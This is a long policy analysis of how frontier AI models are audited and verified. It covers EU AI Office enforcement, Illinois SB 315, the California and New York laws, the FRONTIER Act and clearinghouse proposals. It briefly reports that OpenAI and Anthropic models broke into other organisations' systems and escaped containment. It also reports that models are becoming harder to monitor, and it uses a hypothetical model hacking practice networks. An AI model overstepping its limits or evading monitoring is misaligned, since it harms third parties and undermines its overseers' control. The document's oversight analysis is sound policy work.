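The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and businesses that build products on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Anyone can use the complaint tool, but it covers AI systems, such as chatbots, that the Office supervises. It is unclear whether a campaign group could use it to complain that a developer had skipped the outside test of a model. The group would also struggle to find out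 that the test had been skipped, because the developer sends its justification only to the AI Office.

### Who has signed, and what has happened since August 2026

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had declined to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. So the rule on outside evaluators applies to most of the leading American developers, but not to the Chinese companies whose models anyone can download.

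The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties under Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, did not name the companies that received the requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

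In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organisations' systems. The Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen listed "external evaluation" among the subjects of the Office's requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). This is the closest the Commission has publicly come to checking whether signatories follow Appendix 3.5, but it has not published the questions or the answers.

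The Office later asked both companies more questions, some of them contributed by the scientific panel. It wanted to know about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The Commission's Grok investigation is separate because it falls under the Digital Services Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

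Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One likely reason is that OpenAI's models broke out during internal testing, while the Act regulates models that companies put on the EU market. Signatories to the Code have promised to manage risks during development too, but the Code cannot widen the Act's scope.

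That dispute is about the Act's reach, and there has not yet been a public dispute over whether a particular model needed an outside evaluator or whether an evaluator was qualified. Some outside evaluations of signatories' models are public, including those by METR and Apollo Research. But the developers and evaluators arranged these themselves, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company also relied on them to satisfy the Code.

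### Objections to the Code and replies to them

Many critics think the Code trusts developers too much. In November 2026 three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims such as test results and the computing power used in training. They also urged the Commission to follow its information requests by using the rest of its powers, from evaluations to fines.

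In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) makes the related complaint that developers decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public classification of such choices. The complaint is slightly overstated for signatories, who must justify each release to the AI Office and keep a record of key decisions that the office can request. The proposal would still add something, because the public sees little of this information.

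The Code's rules on evaluators' security and on public summaries partly accommodate developers' worries about trade secrets and stolen models. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, look for ways to let outsiders examine models' inner workings safely. Security is a good reason to control how an evaluator works, but not to withhold from the public which evaluator tested a model, for how long and for which risks.

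Outside testing also takes time from developers' staff and can delay other work. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard contracts and having a company employee coordinate the evaluators' visits, which would reduce the staff time and delays but not eliminate them. Small companies can ask the AI Office for help in meeting the Code's rules on outside evaluators.

The shortage of evaluators is more serious. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years. If a hundred models a year each needed a separate 20-day test for each of the four listed risks, the tests would take 8,000 working days, or about 36 teams working full-time. The exception for similar models would reduce this workload, and the chairs urged the Commission to raise or refine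 the threshold. The exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator also addresses the shortage, but it weakens their incentive to help train new evaluators.

The AI Office is also short of staff. In 2025 the chairs recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people, and noted that the UK institute had recruited leading experts without having regulations to enforce. In a later report, Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Pour Demain campaigns for stronger enforcement, but the chairs had reached a similar view after working with the Office for nine months.

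Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies, which would require even more staff. The AI Office is looking first at independent evaluators with employee-like access, and will hold a workshop on them in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should grade these evaluators, how to settle disputes over access, and on what grounds a company might redact or delay a report. For now, each developer settles these questions in its own agreements with evaluators.

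## Illinois and the first law to require independent audits

Illinois requires the largest AI developers by law to have an annual outside audit, whereas in the European Union developers have promised outside tests by signing a voluntary code. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. From 2028, auditors will check whether these developers obey the Act and follow their own safety frameworks, though compliance would not prove that their models are safe.

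### Whom the law covers and what companies must publish

The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up could therefore train a model as capable as OpenAI's without needing an audit, as long as its annual revenue stayed at or below $500 million.

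The Act covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Most of what campaign groups and academics test for, such as bias or Grok's sexualised images, falls outside this definition, so auditors will not look at it.

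From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including securing unreleased models and managing the risks of using its models internally. Section 10(a)(5) adds "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and to judge whether safeguards work.

This is only a duty to describe an approach, so a company could probably meet it by writing that it consults outsiders when it sees fit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that several developers' existing frameworks contain lines such as "we may also solicit external expert input". An auditor has nothing to check in such a line, because the company complies whether or not it consults anyone.

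When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could lawfully report that they were not involved at all, though this would be awkward if its competitors reported more.

### How the audit will work

| Question | What section 10(d) and related provisions require |
|---|---|
| Who may audit? | An outside party with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
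| Who chooses and pays? | The developer, but no payment may depend on the results |
| What does the auditor see? | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist on confidentiality and on-site reading, and may restrict notes and copies |
| What goes in the report? | Whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, an assessment of internal controls, the audit's methods, and any conflicts of interest |
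| Who receives it? | The developer, which has 30 days to send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| What does the public see? | A high-level summary and the redacted report |
| What are the penalties? | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue |

The ban on financial interests would stop Ferrant, the invented developer from earlier, from hiring a firm it partly owned. But the Act does not define a financial interest, and it does not bar auditors who recently worked for the company or hope to be hired again next year. They only have to disclose these conflicts. The state does not approve auditors in advance, though some other proposals would require it to.

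The auditor has a legal right to the necessary material, which METR and Apollo Research lacked in their voluntary work. The Act mentions documents but not interviewing staff or running the model. An auditor could argue that interviews are necessary because the report must assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority, and documents alone would be poor evidence of that.

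The rules on redaction favour the developer. It can remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it describes and justifies each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The developer may make the same kinds of redaction even when the attorney general asks for the report, so officials may have to judge whether a redaction was necessary without seeing what it covers. The Act exempts unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that they may sometimes obtain the full report another way. METR was free to state whether Anthropic's redactions mattered to METR's conclusions, but the Act does not give auditors that right.

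A company breaks the law if it skips the audit, fails to follow its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. An unfavourable audit carries no automatic penalty and does not allow the state to stop a release, but it could give the attorney general evidence for a case.

The fines are small for companies of this size. With $20 billion in annual revenue, Ferrant would earn $3 million in about 80 minutes. Kwame Raoul, the Illinois attorney general, told CBS News that "one could argue 3 million is not enough, but this is a beginning step". A published finding that Ferrant broke its own safety rules might cost it more in lost customers than in fines.

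Developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028, but the Act sets no date by which the auditor must finish, so the public may have to wait for the first reports.

### How a company could pass with a weak framework

Suppose Ferrant uses its fifty practice networks to judge whether a model could carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack. In its framework, Ferrant promises to test each new model with the safeguards switched on. If the model breaks into more than 40 networks, a vice-president must review the release. Ferrant covers the other required subjects in a similar style and states that it "may" consult outside experts.

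With its safeguards on, Ferrant-3 breaks into none of the networks. Ferrant releases it without a review and consults nobody. The auditor reads the logs, confirms that the tests took place and that the score was zero, checks that the framework covers all ten subjects, and reports that Ferrant has substantially complied. The report is accurate, but the version of Ferrant-3 without safeguards broke into 19 networks, and the framework did not require Ferrant to measure that or act on it.

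Suppose a competitor promises that an outside evaluator will spend 20 days testing any model that breaks into more than five networks without safeguards, but the evaluator completes only 17 of those days before the model launches. The competitor would get a worse report than the first company despite being more careful, because its auditor would probably find a material deviation. The attorney general could also seek a fine.

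The Act therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. Publication creates some pressure against this, because outsiders can compare frameworks and a company that makes a material change must publish its reasons within 30 days. Several developers weakened their public promises to pause development despite that pressure.

The auditor could still catch Ferrant in one situation, if the company had made a misleading statement, because the audit covers all of section 10, including its ban on such statements. For example, if Ferrant had announced that Ferrant-3 was incapable of serious cyberattacks while its own files showed otherwise, the auditor could report that. Ferrant could reduce this risk by saying little about the model.

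Scott Wisor, policy director of the campaign group Secure AI, helped shape the bill and acknowledges this limit. Wisor said in Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) that a company can do everything its framework promises, "the evaluator confirms it, and yet it's still a risky thing". As a next step, Wisor wants outsiders to judge whether models are ready for release.

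The NYU Stern Center defends the modest scope because experts still disagree about how to measure safety. That is a good reason not to demand a safety verdict in 2028, but it doesn't justify giving companies complete freedom over their thresholds. For example, a state could require every framework to include a test of the model without safeguards, and an auditor could check that as easily as anything else. The Center itself wants other states to set minimum standards for frameworks.

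### How California and New York dropped their audit clauses

Checking companies' claims had official support in California a year earlier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert working group, recommended a "trust but verify" approach to reduce serious risks while leaving room for innovation. The report did not endorse a particular bill. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the group recommended third-party audits and considered "transparency and independent risk assessment" essential to aligning companies' commercial incentives with public welfare.

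An earlier version of California's SB 53 required annual audits by independent third parties, according to a summary by the bill-tracking service LegiPlex. After amendments on 5 September 2025, the California Legislature's digest of the bill listed frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but no audit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. Developers must also send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025).

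New York legislators removed the audit requirement from the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, before they passed it. The version that the New York State Senate printed on 3 June 2025 required an annual audit. The next version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), did not. Open States, which tracks legislation, dates that version to 9 June, three days before the bill passed. The bill's text therefore contradicts the NYU Stern Center, which writes that the state passed an audit requirement and later removed it, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), which treats the audit as part of the original act.

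The later negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul therefore cannot explain why the bill lost its audit requirement, although earlier lobbying might. Those negotiations did weaken the bill in other ways. The version the legislature passed banned the release of any model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and allowed fines up to $30 million. The final law drops the ban and caps fines at $3 million. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry on sponsors who wanted stronger rules.

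Illinois's audit clause closely follows the wording of the one New York abandoned, but adds rules on auditors' competence, financial interests and pay. The New York draft was tougher in two respects. State officials could have demanded the audit report with only the redactions that federal law required. The auditor would also have had to check compliance with the whole section, including the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which would have brought the audit much closer to a judgement on safety.

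All three laws now require large developers to publish a framework and to disclose, when they release a model, whether outsiders helped assess it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
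| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Main recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

California and New York thus rely on outsiders to read what companies publish and on companies to report their own incidents. Incident reports are useful, but they come after something has gone wrong, and a company can't report an incident it fails to notice. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

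New York's RAISE Act may make the Illinois audits more useful. Its final text, published by the New York State Senate, requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, a phrase missing from the Illinois law. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, add that New York's new state office can make rules. If companies publish one framework for all three states, auditors in Illinois would have more specific promises to check.

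### Who supported and opposed the Illinois audit

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Anthropic told WIRED (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*) that the law would help "establish a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet". Both companies already publish frameworks and work with outside evaluators, so the law adds relatively little work for them and binds competitors that do less. Anthropic, Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state agency were among those who asked for amendments. The amendments postponed the deadline from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the law creates no civil liability, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

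Trade groups opposed the audit requirement. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress argued that the requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors or settled methods.

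They were right about the state of the field, because the Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and nobody has yet agreed any for frontier AI. The NYU Stern Center replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to develop them, and that a legal duty will create demand for the work. TechNet's complaint about subjectivity would be stronger if auditors had to declare a model safe. Deciding whether Ferrant ran a test it had promised takes much less judgement, although auditors will still have to decide what counts as "substantial" compliance.

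Civil-society groups had pushed for laws like these for some time. Secure AI and the youth campaign group Encode were among the sponsors of SB 53, and Wisor called the Illinois Act "a huge step forward". The Center for Democracy and Technology is more cautious. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest, but that it is still notoriously hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend.

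### Whether federal law may override the states

President Trump warned states in late 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later Illinois and others were increasingly doing so, as Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. A presidential warning cannot override state laws on its own, though Congress can by passing a federal law. An attempt in 2025 to have Congress suspend state AI laws failed. Compulsory audits also have some Republican support. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a bill by Sarah Lightner, a Republican state representative in Michigan, that includes third-party audits.

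OpenAI has proposed that Congress write the three states' laws into federal law and then bar states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It calls this "reverse federalism". The proposal appeals to developers because it would give them a single set of rules. Its effect on audits would depend on the final text. A federal law that copied SB 315 in full would extend the audit requirement to the whole country, while one that copied only what the three states' laws have in common would abolish it.

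The Illinois Act allows for a federal law that leaves state rules in place. Section 17 lets a developer comply by following federal requirements instead, but only if those include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. New York's similar provision covers only incident reporting. Neither provision could keep a state law in force if Congress expressly overrode it.

Until Congress acts, the three states may set the standard for the country. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the states together account for about 40% of the American AI market, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. Even if they don't, customers and regulators everywhere could read an audit report published for Illinois.

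## Proposals for approved private auditors

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 but will not approve auditors in advance. Other proposals would have the state set the aim and approve private auditors, who would do most of the checking. These proposals differ over who picks the auditor, who pays, and what happens when an auditor finds a serious problem.

### Four levels of assurance

Even an approved auditor can audit superficially, so people who rely on an audit need to know how thorough it was. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed grading audits by four assurance levels.

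| Level | Time and access | What an audit could find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
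| 2. Moderate | Months at least; a partial view of models' inner workings, samples of training logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Carelessness; favourable results that the company has cherry-picked | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to all models and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major training runs the company has not disclosed | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself |
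| 4. Very high | Continuous; checks on the computer hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In the earlier invented example of Ferrant-3, a first-level auditor could switch off the filters around the model but perhaps not its trained refusals, and so might see few successful break-ins. A second-level auditor could remove every safeguard, see the model break into 19 networks, and learn from the records that Ferrant had left a similar result out of its system card. If Ferrant were also secretly training a much larger model, a third-level auditor could probably notice by comparing Ferrant's computing power with the use the company can account for. Catching a small secret training run would take a fourth-level audit.

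Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI. Evaluators can already work at that level, and even a limited audit is better evidence than a company's self-assessment. They want the most advanced developers to aim for the second level soon, because it relies mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's statements and covers more than a single system. They consider the third level very difficult at present and the fourth infeasible.

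Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit, $1 million or more for the second level, and several million dollars a year for the top two. Developers with billions in revenue could afford any of these, but trained auditors and safe ways to share secrets are in shorter supply.

At both levels they recommend, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it, a serious limit that they acknowledge. A second-level audit would therefore be poor at catching a dishonest developer, though good at catching a careless one.

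Brundage and colleagues expected the second level to be feasible by mid-2026, given enough investment. By their criteria, METR's embedded work at Anthropic came fairly close to that level in time and access. But METR was studying how far AI speeds up research and did not assess whether Anthropic's safety and security practices as a whole were sound.

### SB 813 and the question of liability

Other proposals go beyond grading audits and would create independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government authorises to certify AI systems or developers. California's SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, was an early example. Under a 2025 version, the state attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have been voluntary. A developer whose certified model injured someone or damaged property could have used the certificate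 as a defence in court.

Suppose a thief uses Ferrant-3 to empty a small firm's bank account, and the firm sues Ferrant for carelessness. Under that version of SB 813, Ferrant could have answered that an approved body had certified the model.

There is a reasonable case for such a defence, because companies need some reason to join a voluntary scheme and an expert body may judge a model's safeguards better than a jury can. But the firm would be less likely to get its money back, even though it had no say in who certified the model. Ferrant would also have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier and, once certified, less reason to fix any danger the certifier had missed.

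Dario Amodei rejects this trade. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability", and that lawsuits alone are not enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees with both points. A court could still treat a good audit as evidence that a company took care, even if the law gave audits no special weight.

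### The FRONTIER Act

A compulsory scheme does not need to offer companies a legal defence in return for joining. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make verification mandatory for the biggest developers and gives them no such protection. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and shows that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July. The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January.

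The bill grew out of a broader draft from June, the Great American AI Act. Under that draft, the director of CAISI, the American testing institute, would have licensed the verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* noted that the draft relied entirely on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto. The July bill moves the licensing to an under secretary of commerce and lets the government stop a model in an emergency.

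It would set up two kinds of check. The largest companies would need both.

| | Compliance audit | Licensed verification |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Who checks | A competent outside auditor, with no licence required | An organisation licensed by the under secretary |
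| Main question | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's safeguards good enough? |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Who first receives the report | The company | The company and the under secretary, at the same time |

The compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois, but auditors would have an explicit right to question staff and examine systems as well as read documents. A company with a weak framework could pass the Illinois audit but not licensed verification, because the verifier would have to judge whether the framework itself was adequate.

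The bill defines "adequate" to mean that a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh the risk that remains. Suppose a verifier expects Ferrant-3 to produce $200 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it causes a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. Many people would refuse that gamble, especially as Ferrant and its customers would get much of the benefit while other people would bear much of the risk. The bill leaves verifiers and the Commerce Department to work out how to estimate these numbers, and a very dangerous model could pass if the forecast of its benefits is optimistic enough.

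If the verifier reports that Ferrant's safeguards against cyberattacks are too weak and recommends a fix, Ferrant has 14 days to reply with its plans. The verifier then has seven days to say whether they are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Ferrant must send the under secretary its response and the verifier's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. If an official thinks Ferrant has removed too much, the under secretary can read the full version and rule on the redactions. METR and Apollo Research have no such government backing in their agreements with developers.

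Ferrant could still refuse the fix. Under the bill, it would face fines of up to $1 million a day for denying access or failing to respond, but none for rejecting the verifier's advice. The Commerce Department could write rules on when corrections are compulsory. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate — and a bipartisan solution*, which supports the bill, an attorney general could ask a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous. The bill's text only partly supports this. It lets attorneys general ask a court to enforce the duties in the bill, but accepting the verifier's advice is not clearly one of them.

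The secretary of commerce could stop a model directly, but only if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours. A first order would last up to 45 days, and the secretary could follow it with renewable 90-day orders. Breaking an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer could ask for a hearing and later challenge a final order in court. Officials could not use other powers, such as the export controls they placed on Anthropic's models in June, to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. These rules would be much clearer than the present arrangement, but they would not let the secretary directly stop a model with inadequate safeguards unless the danger was imminent.

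### Whether competition would improve the verifiers

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act like that it does not write specific tests into law. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the Act can remain flexible as models and best practices change. A Washington Examiner article argues that Congress should not just fund CAISI to run the tests, because the necessary tests don't exist yet. Licensing several organisations would let them try different methods.

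That is a fair argument for having more than one tester. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this model, goes further and predicts a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

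Real-world outcomes are a slow way to find a bad verifier, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a careful verifier's client has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless verifier's client has a 3% chance. After five years, the careful verifier has a 95% chance of a clean record (0.99⁵), and the careless one has an 86% chance (0.97⁵). Developers may also prefer the careless one because it asks for fewer changes. The government would therefore have to judge verifiers on their methods and on smaller failures, without waiting for a catastrophe.

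The bill would require each applicant for a verifier's licence to submit its tests and methods for approval, show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose where its money comes from. The under secretary could order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the market was competitive and the verifiers were independent. But developers would still choose which licensed verifier to use, so they could move to a more lenient one.

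The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few organisations might accept the work without some protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But a negligent verifier would risk little beyond losing its licence, so the protection makes sense only if officials are willing to revoke licences.

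The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes industry critics' complaint that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. The July bill lets developers set security rules for verifiers and remove trade secrets from published reports. These provisions address much of that concern, although a verifier working for several developers would still learn secrets from each.

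State governments might have a different objection, because the bill would stop them from imposing their own audit requirements on developers for catastrophic risks. It would probably override the Illinois audit and replace it with a stronger one for most affected companies.

### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would assign auditors to companies, so that companies could not choose their own. The clearinghouse would also accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and oversee their work. Industry fees would fund the system and help new auditors get started.

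Suppose one of three accredited firms is known to be lenient. If Ferrant can choose, it will probably hire that firm every year, and the other two will notice why they are losing work. If the clearinghouse assigns firms at random, each has a one-in-three chance of getting Ferrant, regardless of how it judged its last client. Random assignment stops leniency from bringing in business, which disclosure rules alone cannot do.

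The Federation compares AI with cars, toys and medicines, whose makers cannot simply certify their own products. It complains that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by companies or by vendors they select. The complaint is broadly right about outside tests that use non-public information, but it leaves out tests by government institutes and by researchers who examine public models without permission.

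The plan's main weakness is its opt-in fees. Careful companies might join to earn public trust, while those that most need a strict auditor might stay out. A company could also leave after a bad report. Congress could solve both problems by combining the clearinghouse with a compulsory audit such as the one in the FRONTIER Act.

Political control is harder to prevent. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and that this is a reason to let private auditors do the technical work under government oversight. But the clearinghouse would assign auditors to companies, so an administration that controlled it could send the harshest auditor to a company it disliked. Assigning auditors by lottery would limit that danger if officials did not also control which firms were in the draw.

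### Amodei's outline for legislation

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a limit on how fast the whole industry advances.

The second principle is closest to the other proposals. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that government agencies, or organisations they license, would have to test frontier models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The third principle would require every frontier company to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

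This goes further than the FRONTIER Act, because the government could act against an unacceptable risk without showing that a catastrophe was imminent. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes the combined effect as something close to a licence to train. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, which would leave Illinois free to keep its audit.

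OpenAI's position is much milder than Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology describes OpenAI's June proposal as including an evaluator that could not block a release, whereas Anthropic had proposed government testing modelled on aviation. OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on AI's capabilities on the same day as Amodei's November essay, but Parekh notes that they did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

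Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Some supporters of regulation share the worry about capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (September 2026), Noah rejected Trump's view that no regulation is needed but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

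Anthropic could gain from the plan. Limiting the industry's pace would tend to preserve the lead of whichever company was already ahead, and a large company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a small one. But other parts of the plan are against Anthropic's interests. The government could stop Anthropic's training runs, states could add stricter rules, and the company could still be sued even if it complied. A company that wanted only to control its regulator would probably have asked for protection from all three.

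In the essay, Amodei had already answered part of the charge by warning against relying on big technology companies to regulate themselves. A single careless company could endanger the public, however well the others behaved. This is a good argument for a law that binds every company, but it does not settle who should write that law. Congress could accept Amodei's argument and still let people without a stake in any developer set the thresholds and license the testers.

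An earlier criticism of Amodei has had more effect, or at least the November outline fits it better. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objected to comparing embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's September plan offered voluntary access, whereas the November outline would back evaluators with a government that could block a model.

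The outline's chances are uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Senate Democrats have promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that Trump would veto it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

### What Enron and the 737 MAX suggest

Other industries have relied on approved private checkers, and two of the best-known failures came from different faults.

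The energy company Enron hid large debts in partnerships that it kept out of its main accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved those accounts until shortly before Enron collapsed in December 2001. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. When one Andersen partner challenged Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took the partner off the account. Andersen was under pressure because it did not want to lose a valuable client. The ban in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act on fees that depend on a favourable opinion would not have removed this pressure, because Andersen's fee did not depend on one.

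The clearinghouse would address this conflict of interest most directly, because Enron could not have rewarded or dismissed an auditor that someone else had assigned. The clearinghouse would also need to stop auditors from selling consulting to the companies they examine. Congress banned auditors from selling many such services to their audit clients after Enron collapsed. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors at the third level to get their funding from someone other than the company they audit. They also want a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies. The FRONTIER Act would provide similar oversight through licensing, but would let developers choose their auditors.

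Some evaluators are less exposed to this pressure than Andersen's Houston office, which depended heavily on Enron. In the discussion below *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be a setback for Redwood but would not threaten its existence.

An independent auditor might still have missed the fraud at Enron, because the company's managers were deliberately deceiving people. By the criteria of Brundage and colleagues, an honest auditor working at either of the levels they now recommend could have missed such a fraud.

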